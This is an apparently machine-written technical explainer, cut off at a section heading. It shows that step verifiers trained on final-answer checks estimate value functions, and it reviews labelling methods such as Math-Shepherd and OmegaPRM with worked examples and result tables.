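# Process rewards as value and advantage functions of an outcome reward

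## Solving a problem in steps as a decision process with one reward at the end

A large language model usually writes its solution to a mathematics problem in steps and gives the answer last. If the correct answer is known, a short program can compare the model's answer with it. Checking the steps is much harder, because someone has to read them and follow the argument. Researchers therefore often train a second language model, called a verifier or a reward model, to score whole solutions or parts of them.

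In an early and influential version from OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021) collected 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. A verifier trained on those marks then ranked 100 new solutions to each test problem, and the system returned the top one. This improved performance roughly as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have.

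Since then, researchers have moved to scoring each step of a solution with a step verifier, which most papers call a process reward model (PRM). *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PRMs as central to research on spending extra computation on a problem at answering time and on identifying which steps of a long solution contributed to its result. Both lines of research take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take.

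### Prefixes, steps and the outcome reward

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent takes an action in the current state, moves to a new state, and may receive a reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) treats a written solution as a Markov decision process. The problem x is the first state. The model writes a step a₁, and the problem together with that step forms the next state. The model then writes a₂, and so on up to a maximum number of steps. Each state is therefore a prefix, meaning the problem plus everything written so far. The Markov condition holds automatically because the prefix contains the whole history. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each possible next step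 a after a prefix s. Here the policy is a language model.

Every step has a reward of zero except the last, which has the outcome reward R. R is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

An action can be a shorter or longer piece of text, depending on the method. Setlur and colleagues split solutions into actions at line breaks. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) treats each token (a word or word fragment that a language model produces in one step) as an action. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) uses whole turns of an agent, a language model that acts on an outside environment. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes older preference-based fine-tuning as a process with a single action, the entire response, which leaves no intermediate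 state to score. The definitions below apply to any of the smaller action sizes.

### Value, Q-value and advantage

Fix a policy π and a prefix s. The value of s is the expected outcome reward when π finishes the solution from there:

V(s) = E[R | start from s and let π finish]

Because R is either 0 or 1, this expectation is the probability that π reaches a correct final answer from s. If V(s) = 0.3, about three in ten of the completions π generates from s will end in a correct answer.

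V can be read as a probability only if the reward is not discounted. Much of reinforcement learning multiplies a reward by some γ below 1 for each step of delay, which would make a long correct solution count for less than a short one. Zhang and colleagues keep such a factor in their formulation for agents. Han and Hu use no discount, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives γ = 1 as the usual practice for language models.

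The Q-value applies to a step. It is the expected outcome reward after taking step a at prefix s and letting π write the rest:

Q(s, a) = E[R | take a at s, then let π finish]

The step a can be any step at all, including one that π would rarely write. Averaging the Q-values over the steps that π does write, each weighted by its probability, gives back the value of the prefix:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

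*AgentPRM* (2025) defines the same two functions for agents. Q is the chance of future success after an action, and V is the average of Q over the policy's actions.

The advantage of a step is its Q-value minus the value of the prefix where the policy took it:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A step has a positive advantage when it does better than the policy's average step at that point. Since V is the average of the Q-values under π, the advantages at any prefix average to zero under π. All three quantities depend on the policy, so when there is more than one policy, a superscript shows which one is meant, as in V^π.

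A small example will do for most purposes. For some problem x, the policy writes one of two first steps, a or b, each half the time. After a it goes on to a correct answer 6 times in 10, and after b 2 times in 10. The value of the bare problem is then

V(x) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

and the advantages follow by subtraction.

| First step | How often the policy writes it | Q-value | Advantage |
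|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

### From Q-values to values of prefixes

In any Markov decision process, the Bellman equation ties the two kinds of value together:

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the expectation runs over all the next states that might follow. Written solutions simplify this a great deal. The immediate reward is zero until the end. The next state is also certain, because it is just the old prefix with the new step appended; *From r to Q* (2024) writes the transition as f(s, a) = s|a, where the bar stands for joining two pieces of text. With nothing to add and nothing to average over, the equation becomes

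Q(s, a) = V(s′)

For the last step this needs a convention, which is to let the value of a finished solution be its outcome reward R. (Han and Hu do the bookkeeping differently. They pay R on the final token and give the state after it a value of zero, and the Q-values come out the same.)

Substituting into the definition of advantage gives

A(s, a) = V(s′) − V(s)

A step's advantage is the chance of success after it minus the chance of success before it. In the example, writing a raises the policy's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, so the advantage of a is 0.2. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, use this form to train language models and note that it relies on the language environment being deterministic. Setlur and colleagues write the same quantity as the Q-value of the current step minus the Q-value of the previous step, which is also valid because the environment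 is deterministic. Anyone who can estimate V for arbitrary prefixes therefore needs no separate model for Q or A.

### When a tool or a user replies

The identity Q(s, a) = V(s′) breaks once something other than the policy writes part of the next prefix in a way that the step does not settle. An agent may send a search query and then continue from whatever comes back, or ask a user a question and get any of a hundred answers. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, model this as a random transition at the end of each agent step. The same prefix and the same step can then lead to many different next prefixes, and only the averaged form survives:

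Q(s, a) = E[V(s′)]

Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of finishing its task and sends a search query. Half the time the search returns the page it needs, and its chance rises to 0.9. Otherwise the search returns junk, and its chance falls to 0.1. The Q-value of the query is therefore 0.5 and its advantage is zero, which means the query is as good as the agent's average action. But the change in value from before the query to after the reply is +0.4 or −0.4, depending on what the search returns. Averaging this change over many replies gives the query's advantage, but a single run can't separate that advantage from the luck of the reply.

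Using a tool does not by itself make what comes next unpredictable. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator that filled in the results of sums. A calculator always returns the same result for the same sum, so the prefix and the step still determine what comes next. This no longer holds when replies are unpredictable, and Choudhury distinguishes agent tasks from mathematical reasoning on this basis. Most work on step verifiers so far has been on mathematical reasoning.

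### Verifiers and the uses of their scores

An outcome verifier (called an outcome reward model, or ORM, in most papers) takes a problem and a finished solution and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. A step verifier takes the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, and returns a score for the new step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives nearly the same definitions.

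In practice, outcome and process verifiers are harder to tell apart. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues preferred was an outcome verifier, since it was trained on final answers only, but it made a prediction after every token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests classifying verifiers by their training labels, and reserves the term "process reward model" for those whose training loss uses a label for each step. Those labels may come from people, as in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), or from a procedure that uses only final answers.

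The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. With a perfect scorer and independent samples, this fails only when all N solutions are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − V(x))ᴺ. In the example, four samples would raise the success rate from 0.4 to about 0.87. Real scorers do worse, and Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the growing risk of sampling a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. A step verifier can also rank complete solutions once its user combines each solution's step scores into one number, such as their mean or minimum.

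Beam search applies the scores earlier, to incomplete solutions. It keeps a fixed number B of prefixes, samples several possible next steps from each, scores every resulting prefix, keeps the best B and repeats. In the example, suppose that B = 1, two first steps are sampled at random and the scorer is accurate. The search keeps a unless both samples are b, which happens one time in four, so the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.4 to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5 before any further selection. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that no one search method was best for every problem. Choosing the method and its settings according to the problem's difficulty could beat plain best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) mentions perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language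 model, as a possible substitute for a verifier's scores. Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents, because nobody can list in advance the states that an action might lead to, and instead picks the best of N candidate responses at each turn.

Step scores can also serve as rewards in training. Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of the policy in the direction that raises J, its expected outcome reward:

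∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes step aₜ more likely. The advantage scales this term and sets its sign, so the update makes steps with positive advantage more likely and steps with negative advantage less likely.

Training does not require step scores. Han and Hu show that replacing the advantage with the outcome reward minus a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged. With V(x) = 0.4 as the baseline, each step of a correct solution gets +0.6 and each step of a wrong one gets −0.4. For solutions that begin with a, the average is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.2, which is the advantage of a. But two in ten solutions that begin with b succeed, and each of these gives b +0.6, which pushes the policy towards b. It takes many samples for the average to settle near b's advantage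 of −0.2, whereas a reliable step score would give b that value immediately.

In Choudhury's experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters went from 64.9% to 88.1% success on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, after three rounds of training against a step verifier. The training used a preference-based method instead of the plain gradient above. Picking the best of 16 candidates at each turn raised success to 91.0%. But in a run where the verifier was trained on 10,000 played games, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the verifier's scores kept rising.

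When a person reads a step and marks it correct, the label at least refers to that step. An answer check covers only the last line of the solution, and a solution can reach a right answer after a wrong step or a wrong answer after a sound one. If only the final answer was checked, we still need to define what a score on the third step means.

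## Why a verifier trained on final answers learns a value function

If a step verifier is trained only on labels from checking final answers, its score on a step estimates V after that step. V is the chance that the policy that generated the training solutions goes on to a correct answer. The verifier learns this without being designed to, because of a property of squared error and cross-entropy, the two usual training losses.

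### The best score for a prefix

Take one prefix s and all the training solutions that begin with it. Some have the label y = 1 and the rest have y = 0. The verifier reads only s, so it must give all of them the same score f. Let p = E[y | s] be the share with label 1. Writing f − y as (f − p) + (p − y) and squaring gives an expected error of

E[(f − y)² | s] = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The cross term vanishes because p − y averages to zero. Since p(1 − p) does not depend on f, the error is smallest at f = p.

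Cross-entropy has its minimum in the same place. The expected loss is

L(f) = −p log f − (1 − p) log(1 − f)

and its derivative, (f − p) / (f(1 − f)), is negative for f below p and positive for f above it.

All this holds for any yes-or-no label. Now let the label be the outcome reward R, and let a policy π write everything after s. Then

p = E[R | start from s and let π finish] = V^π(s)

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) proved this for squared error and right-or-wrong answers in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. Nikulkov's (2026) proof in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* covers any final score with finite variance, so it also applies to graded rewards. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the process reward of a step as this probability.

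In the running example, 100 sampled solutions would include about 50 that begin with a, of which 30 are correct. Giving all 50 the same score f produces a total squared error of 30(1 − f)² + 20f². This error is 20 at f = 1 and 12.5 at f = 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 12 at f = 0.6. For b, with 10 correct solutions out of 50, the minimum is at f = 0.2. For the bare problem, with 40 correct out of 100, it is at f = 0.4. The scores 0.6 and 0.2 are the Q-values of a and b in the earlier table, and 0.4 is the value of the bare problem.

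Some other losses are minimized by a different score. Under absolute error, |f − y|, the best score is the median label, which is 1 after a and 0 after b. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference, as expected if the same score minimizes both.

### Copying an outcome or sampling new ones

The way to label prefixes that takes the least work is to check a solution's final answer once and give the result to every prefix of that solution. If a ten-step solution goes wrong in its last step, all ten prefixes are labeled 0, even though nine of them may end in a good step.

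*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects that copying gives all prefixes the same training signal and ignores what each contributed to the outcome. That is true within one solution, but across many solutions the average labels differ, because 60% of the solutions through a succeed and only 20% of those through b. The objection is therefore about having too few solutions for the averages to settle. The proposed remedy is a loss that matches only the aggregate of a solution's scores to its outcome. This removes the conflict between labels, but the proof above no longer determines each prefix's score.

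The alternative is to sample K new completions from each prefix and use the fraction that succeed as the label, as the Math-Shepherd method does. If the same policy writes the completions, the target is unchanged. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) explains that the outcome of one sampled solution is already a single-rollout estimate of V, and that K independent rollouts estimate the same quantity with less variance. For a copied label, the single rollout is the rest of the original solution.

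The variance of a copied label around the true value is V(1 − V), and averaging over K fresh rollouts divides it by K. The noise is therefore largest for prefixes with values near 0.5 and almost disappears for prefixes that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. After step a, where V = 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.49 for a single label and 0.17 for an average of eight. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (Sun, Li et al., 2025) treats the number of successes as a draw from a binomial distribution.

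Resampling reduces label noise but requires more sampling. For a ten-step solution, sampling eight new completions after each of the first nine steps takes 72 completions, all for prefixes of one solution. The same effort could produce dozens of new solutions with copied labels, which would be noisier but cover many more prefixes. Resampling does part of the averaging before the verifier is trained, while copying leaves it all to training.

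Copied labels also have errors that move together. If a solution has T prefixes with scores f₁ to f_T and average score f̄, then

(1/T) Σₜ (fₜ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/T) Σₜ (fₜ − f̄)²

The last term is the variance of the scores within the solution, so every training example penalises scores that vary from step to step. With unlimited data the overall minimum is still V, but with limited data the penalty can leave the scores too flat. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* identifies such an implicit variance penalty as a cause of "value flattening" in critics, the value models that the training algorithm PPO fits alongside the policy. It also finds that neighbouring prefixes produce largely redundant updates, and recommends training the critic on only some prefixes.

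Recent large-scale work still copies the final outcome to each token of a rollout as its label. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a value model trained this way, with cross-entropy, on 2.5 million reasoning traces from DeepSeek models. *KARL* (2026) applies the method to agents that search for knowledge. A small 4-billion-parameter model, trained on the agent's own outcomes, was enough to steer the agent towards better answers.

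### The policy that writes the prefixes and the policy that completes them

Resampling makes it possible for one policy, μ, to write the prefixes and another, π, to complete them. Write μ(s) for the share of training examples that have s as their prefix. The expected squared error over the whole training set is then

Σₛ μ(s) [ (f(s) − V^π(s))² + V^π(s)(1 − V^π(s)) ]

The policy that writes the prefixes acts only as a weight, which determines which prefixes appear in training often enough for the verifier to score them accurately. The quantity the verifier estimates at each of these prefixes depends only on π.

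If μ writes b only once in a hundred solutions and the original policy still completes them, the correct score after b is still 0.2, but the verifier has little data to learn it from. If a stronger model completes the solutions instead, and succeeds 9 times in 10 after a and 8 times in 10 after b, the scores will approach 0.9 and 0.8 regardless of which model wrote the first step.

When labels are copied, the policy that writes the training solutions is also the one whose success the verifier learns to predict, so choosing it for one role affects the other. Cobbe and colleagues trained their solution-writing model for only two passes over the data because its solutions became less diverse after that. They wanted good coverage, but the choice also determined whose success the verifier would predict. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* recommends a model that takes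 little compute to run, gives diverse answers and is sometimes right, and this choice also determines whose success is predicted. Pooling solutions from several policies and copying the labels makes the target at s an average of those policies' values, weighted by how likely each policy is to have written s.

Training changes the policy π, so a verifier trained earlier gradually falls out of date. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) retrained their verifier after every round of reinforcement learning when they started from a prompted model. When they started from a fine-tuned model, they left it fixed because retraining had made no significant difference in preliminary tests. Nikulkov also kept a verifier frozen throughout training and got a policy of comparable quality. An outdated value function may do little damage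 as long as it still ranks the candidate steps in roughly the right order.

### What has to hold for the result

The proof applies only at positions where the training loss is applied. If a verifier is trained only on its prediction at the end of each solution, the loss does not constrain its earlier scores. Nikulkov tested this on reward models trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. A standard model based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response 92.6% of the time when given the full text, but only 51.1% when given the first half. Adding loss terms that tie each intermediate score to the next score and to the final one raised accuracy on first halves to 84.7%.

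The verifier must also be flexible enough to represent V. If it can't tell a from b, its best score for both is their average, 0.4. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large solution-writing model with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which suggested to them that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. A more direct check is to measure the correlation between a model's predictions and its residuals, which is zero if the predictions are exact conditional expectations. Nikulkov found a positive correlation and concluded that the model was not using all the information in the prefix. This evidence is imperfect because Nikulkov ran the check separately on preferred and rejected responses, and the correlation is guaranteed to be zero only when the two are pooled.

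The data requirement is harder to meet. The score that minimises the loss on a finite training set is the fraction of *training* solutions through s that were correct. For a first step, that fraction may be computed from dozens of solutions. Later in a solution, almost every prefix occurs exactly once, so the fraction is the 0 or 1 assigned to that one solution. A verifier that fits its training set perfectly has therefore memorised outcomes instead of learning V. It gets closer to V only by giving similar prefixes similar scores.

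*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, reports this failure in a value model with 3 billion parameters, which memorised its training episodes after two passes and performed at chance on new ones. The researchers switched to a smaller model, trained it for one pass and monitored it on episodes it had not seen. Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers gave no benefit when there were few training problems, and Yu and colleagues warn that outcome labels may require a considerably larger dataset than step labels.

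If the answer checker makes mistakes, the verifier learns the probability that the checker accepts the answer. Suppose it accepts one wrong answer in ten. The targets in the example become 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 after a and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 after b, which are too high but in the right order. Errors that depend on the step are more dangerous because they can reverse that order. If the checker accepts 60% of the wrong answers that follow b, the target after b rises to 0.68, above the 0.64 after a. For coding agents, *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) defines success as a program change that passes its tests, so the value includes the chance that an incorrect change passes.

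Selecting solutions by their outcome changes the target even when every label is correct. Suppose 20 of the 60 incorrect solutions in the example are discarded at random to match the 40 correct ones. This leaves about 30 correct and 13 incorrect solutions through a, and 10 correct and 27 incorrect through b. The best scores are then 0.69 for a, 0.27 for b and 0.5 for the bare problem. Steps within this problem are still ranked in the same order, but their scores are no longer probabilities of success and can't be compared with scores on a problem where the balance was different. Keeping only correct solutions gives every prefix a score of 1. Dropping whole problems is safer because every prefix includes its problem, so the averages within the remaining problems stay the same, provided the choice of problems doesn't depend on the same sampled solutions.

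### From token scores to a value head

Cobbe and colleagues already described their verifier, which predicted the outcome after every token, as "a token-level value function". They preferred it for practical reasons to a solution-level verifier, which made one prediction at the end of the solution. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate, while the solution-level verifier soon began to overfit. They suggested that predicting the outcome throughout encourages the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the answer. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made the solution-level verifier about as accurate, so much of the token-level verifier's advantage may have been protection against overfitting.

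A year later, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind moved the verifier's predictions to the ends of steps and labelled each step with the solution's final outcome. They noted that choosing the step with the highest score maximises the estimated probability of eventually reaching the right answer. They also had people mark the first major mistake in each of 162 validation solutions, which contained 913 steps. The outcome-trained verifier agreed with these human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77%.

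Reading the verifier as a value function explains part of this. After an early step the outcome is still open, so even a perfect verifier will often predict it wrongly. In the running example, the best guess after the first step is "correct" for a and "incorrect" for b, and this guess is right only 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 70% of the time. The correctness of the steps so far, however, is already settled. But Uesato and colleagues saw a similar pattern at the last step alone, when the answer has already been given. Their own explanation, that the model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer, fits that case better. They cautioned that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. They had also gathered step labels on problems that the policy's majority vote got wrong, so the figures may not carry over to easier problems.

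Yu and colleagues concluded that an outcome-trained verifier should guide the search while solutions are still incomplete. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems from Cobbe and colleagues, and on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when it sampled 20 or 100 solution paths.

| Method | GSM8K, 20 paths | GSM8K, 100 paths | Game of 24, 20 paths | Game of 24, 100 paths |
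|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 53.3% | 57.4% | 10.3% | 11.7% |
| Outcome verifier ranks finished solutions | 65.5% | 71.9% | 65.3% | 95.3% |
| Outcome-trained value model guides beam search | 69.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% | 98.3% |

Guidance helps most when samples are few. With 100 paths and a stronger model, Mistral 7B, the two verifier methods tied at 84.7% on GSM8K. This may help explain why Uesato and colleagues, who drew 96 samples, found in early experiments that choosing after each step was one to two points worse than ranking whole solutions.

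Yu and colleagues also guided the search with verifiers trained on whether each step was logically correct. On GSM8K these verifiers did as well as the value model, with about 66% of the paths in the final pool correct in both cases. In the Game of 24 they failed to guide the search, since a step there can be valid arithmetic and still make 24 unreachable. Labels for "correct" and labels for "correct and useful for reaching the answer" agreed on 98.6% of steps in GSM8K and on 56.9% in the Game of 24.

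*AlphaMath Almost Zero* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) took its labels from a tree search. The team added a value head, a small extra output layer, to the language model that writes the steps, and scored correct answers +1 and incorrect ones −1. Each simulation of the search walks down a tree of partial solutions, favouring steps that have scored well or rarely been tried, and then expands the tree. If the expansion completes a solution, the search uses its real outcome. Otherwise it uses the value head's prediction, without running a rollout. The search then adds the result to the running average for every step on the path, and these averages become the next training targets for the value head.

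In principle, a prediction can replace an outcome, because the value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes that follow it. Nikulkov proves that fitting each score to the next one, working backwards from the end, gives the same conditional expectation. In practice, errors in the head's predictions pass back to earlier steps. The search also changes the policy that completes the prefixes. If 80% of its visits go to a, the average at the bare problem becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 on the 0-to-1 scale, up from 0.4 under the policy alone.

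Chen and colleagues ran three rounds of search and training on 15,000 questions with known answers and no written solutions. They trained on roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The labels were averages from the search, so this balancing mainly affected which prefixes the value head was trained on. It would have shifted the targets if each prefix had been labeled with its solution's final outcome. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 33.2% to 53.6% when it wrote one solution without search. Using the value head to choose among five candidates at each step raised this to 62.8%, and keeping three prefixes at a time raised it to 66.3%. A majority vote over five solutions, which needs no value head, reached 61.8%. On test problems, the values of steps in incorrect solutions clustered near −1 and, where the value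 head wrongly rated the solution as good, near +1.

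## Labelling steps by sampling completions

Labels from sampled completions are less noisy than copied outcomes but cost much more to make. The usual procedure starts from a set of problems with known answers:

1. A language model writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program cuts each solution into steps, usually at line breaks. Each step ends a new prefix.
3. The rollout policy writes K completions from each prefix, each running to a final answer.
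4. The program compares those answers with the reference answer and records the fraction that match. Some versions record only whether any of them matched.
5. The step verifier trains on the prefixes and their labels, with cross-entropy or squared error.

Step 3 is easy when the prefix is text, because the rollout policy only has to continue the text. It is harder for an agent that cannot undo its earlier actions.

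With K = 8, a common choice, a label can take only nine values, from 0/8 to 8/8. In the running example, the value after step a is 0.6, so no label can match it exactly. The most likely label is 5/8, but 17% of the labels for a will be 3/8 or lower. The value after step b is 0.2, and 20% of its labels will be 3/8 or higher. A single label is therefore weak evidence of which step is better, and the verifier has to learn the difference from many labels.

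### Math-Shepherd

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the common recipe in *Math-Shepherd* to get step labels without paying people to write them. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", an idea they took from tree search in games. They trained language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH and sampled 15 solutions per problem from each, which left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH after they removed duplicates. A different model, LLemma 7B, generated eight completions from every step, so the labels describe LLemma's chance of reaching the correct answer.

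*From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) puts the average solution in this dataset at six to seven steps, which implies roughly 20 million completions. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) compares eight-rollout labelling with a method that derives labels from a model's own probabilities. The second method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens.

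Wang and colleagues tested their step verifier by having it choose among 256 solutions to each test problem. A solution's score was the lowest score among its steps. They also tried a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH500, a subset of 500 MATH test problems.

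| Model that wrote the solutions | Test set | Majority vote | Outcome verifier | Step verifier | Vote weighted by step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| LLemma 34B | GSM8K | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek 67B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA2 70B | MATH500 | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| LLemma 34B | MATH500 | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
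| DeepSeek 67B | MATH500 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

The step verifier beat the outcome verifier by about one point on GSM8K and by two to four points on MATH500. Wang and colleagues suggest that scoring steps helps less on GSM8K because its problems take fewer steps. On MATH500, their verifier also beat one trained on PRM800K, the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They point out that their dataset was four times larger and the human labels were for GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those the verifier had to rank.

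With 10,000 training solutions, the step verifier led the outcome verifier by about four points, which the team describes as better data efficiency. But this comparison counts only the solutions and leaves out the some 40 to 50 extra completions sampled to label the steps of each one. The same amount of sampling could have produced many more training solutions for the outcome verifier.

The team also used the step scores as rewards in PPO training, giving one at the end of each step. This raised Mistral 7B's accuracy with one solution per problem from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome verifier's score at the end of each solution reached 81.8% and 31.3%. The step verifier was worse than a majority vote at choosing among MATH500 solutions from the model trained on step rewards (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues think their original verifier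 was too weak to judge the stronger model.

Math-Shepherd also compared its labels with hand labels for 160 GSM8K steps. With four completions per step from LLaMA2 70B, the yes-or-no labels agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time. The paper lists the amount of computation needed for the completions as a main limitation of the method.

### Finding the first error by binary search

For a wrong solution with M steps, the basic procedure needs about K × M rollouts. *Let's Verify Step by Step* suggested that a verifier can learn enough from labels up to the first wrong step. OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, therefore uses binary search to find only the first wrong step.

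The search starts by sampling K rollouts from the midpoint of a wrong solution. If any rollout succeeds, the search treats the steps so far as correct and moves to the second half. If none succeeds, it treats the first error as having already occurred and moves to the first half. It keeps halving the remaining section in this way until one step is left. In the paper's example of an eight-step solution, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6 and none succeed after step 7, so the search labels step 7 as the first error after testing three prefixes. For a solution in 16 pieces, it tests four prefixes, which takes 32 rollouts at K = 8, compared with 120 for testing all 15 unfinished prefixes.

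OmegaPRM also keeps every rollout. The stored rollouts form a tree of partial solutions with the problem at its root, and any wrong one can become the subject of the next search. To choose among them, the method gives a rollout r from prefix s the score

0.5^(1 − c(s)) × 0.9^(length of r / 500)

where c(s) is the fraction of rollouts from s that succeeded and length is in tokens. A 500-token rollout scores 0.83 if seven of the eight rollouts from its prefix succeeded and 0.49 if only one did. The method adds a bonus for prefixes it has seldom visited and picks the highest total. This favours wrong solutions from points where the policy usually succeeds, on the theory that those contain avoidable mistakes worth learning to detect.

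The OmegaPRM team ran up to 100 searches on each of about 12,000 MATH training problems. With the same computation, labelling every step produced 200,000 examples, while OmegaPRM produced 15 million. Binary search accounts for only part of this 75-fold difference, since it saves a factor of about four on a solution split into 16 pieces. The rest would have to come from reusing rollouts and how the examples are counted. The team trained its verifier on a random tenth of the data.

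Gemini Pro solved about 51% of MATH problems with one attempt. With 64 attempts and a vote weighted by a verifier trained on OmegaPRM's labels, it reached 69.4% on MATH500. Most of that gain came from the extra attempts, since a plain majority vote over the same number of solutions reached 67.2%. The fairest comparison is with a verifier trained on labels for every step, made with rollouts from the same Gemini model. That verifier also reached 67.2%, so OmegaPRM's labels added about two points. For Gemma 2 27B, the majority vote reached 54.7%, the verifier trained on every-step labels 55.2%, and the one trained on OmegaPRM's labels 58.2%. *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies the method to problems with images, described tree search as the most effective way to produce step labels.

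### When no rollout succeeds

The binary search relies on the assumption that a prefix with no successful rollout never recovers. This would be true if the prefix's value V were exactly zero. V is an average of the values of the prefixes that can follow it, and none of those can be negative, so all of them would have to be zero too. But a language model gives almost every text some probability, so a value of exactly zero is rare. The search's only evidence is K failed rollouts, which have probability (1 − V)ᴷ.

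| Value of the prefix | No success in 8 rollouts | No success in 20 | No success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | 36% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With K = 8, the assumption is reliable on problems that the policy often solves but unreliable on hard ones. The search also can't correct a wrong turn, because it never returns to the half it has ruled out. Suppose that a solution in 16 pieces goes wrong only in the last piece, and that every earlier prefix has a value of 0.2. The search tests the prefixes after pieces 8, 12, 14 and 15, and it needs at least one successful completion at each to find the error. Each prefix passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83, so all four pass only about 48% of the time, and otherwise the search labels a correct step as the first error.

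A wrong step can also be labelled correct. If the policy still succeeds one time in ten after a wrong step, eight rollouts will include at least one success 57% of the time, and the search will then move past the error. With 32 rollouts, this happens 97% of the time. Extra rollouts therefore reduce the chance of labelling a correct step wrong but increase the chance of missing a real error.

The OmegaPRM team acknowledges both kinds of noise. To reduce them, it ran 32 rollouts on each problem and dropped the problems with all correct or all wrong answers. Some very hard problems still pass this filter, such as one that the policy solves only once in 32 attempts. If a correct first step leaves the chance of success at 1 in 32, eight rollouts from that step will all fail 78% of the time.

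The harm this does depends on the label. If the verifier trains on the fraction of successes, as it did in OmegaPRM's main results, 0/8 is just a noisy estimate of a low value. Each tested prefix gets new rollouts, so the estimates are still correct on average, and a wrong turn in the search only changes which prefixes get labels. The harm is much greater if someone uses the output as a list of first errors.

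Setlur and colleagues reduce the risk by first using some of their samples to find prefixes with a value above some threshold. They then look for the first step in a wrong solution where the estimated value drops to zero, which they call the "first pit". A run of failures soon after a high-value prefix is better evidence of a real drop than the same run on a problem that the policy rarely solves. After finding the pit, they sample many more rollouts from every prefix up to it. Verifiers trained this way guided beam search better than verifiers trained on randomly sampled solutions, especially when there were few solutions to start from.

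### How many rollouts a label needs

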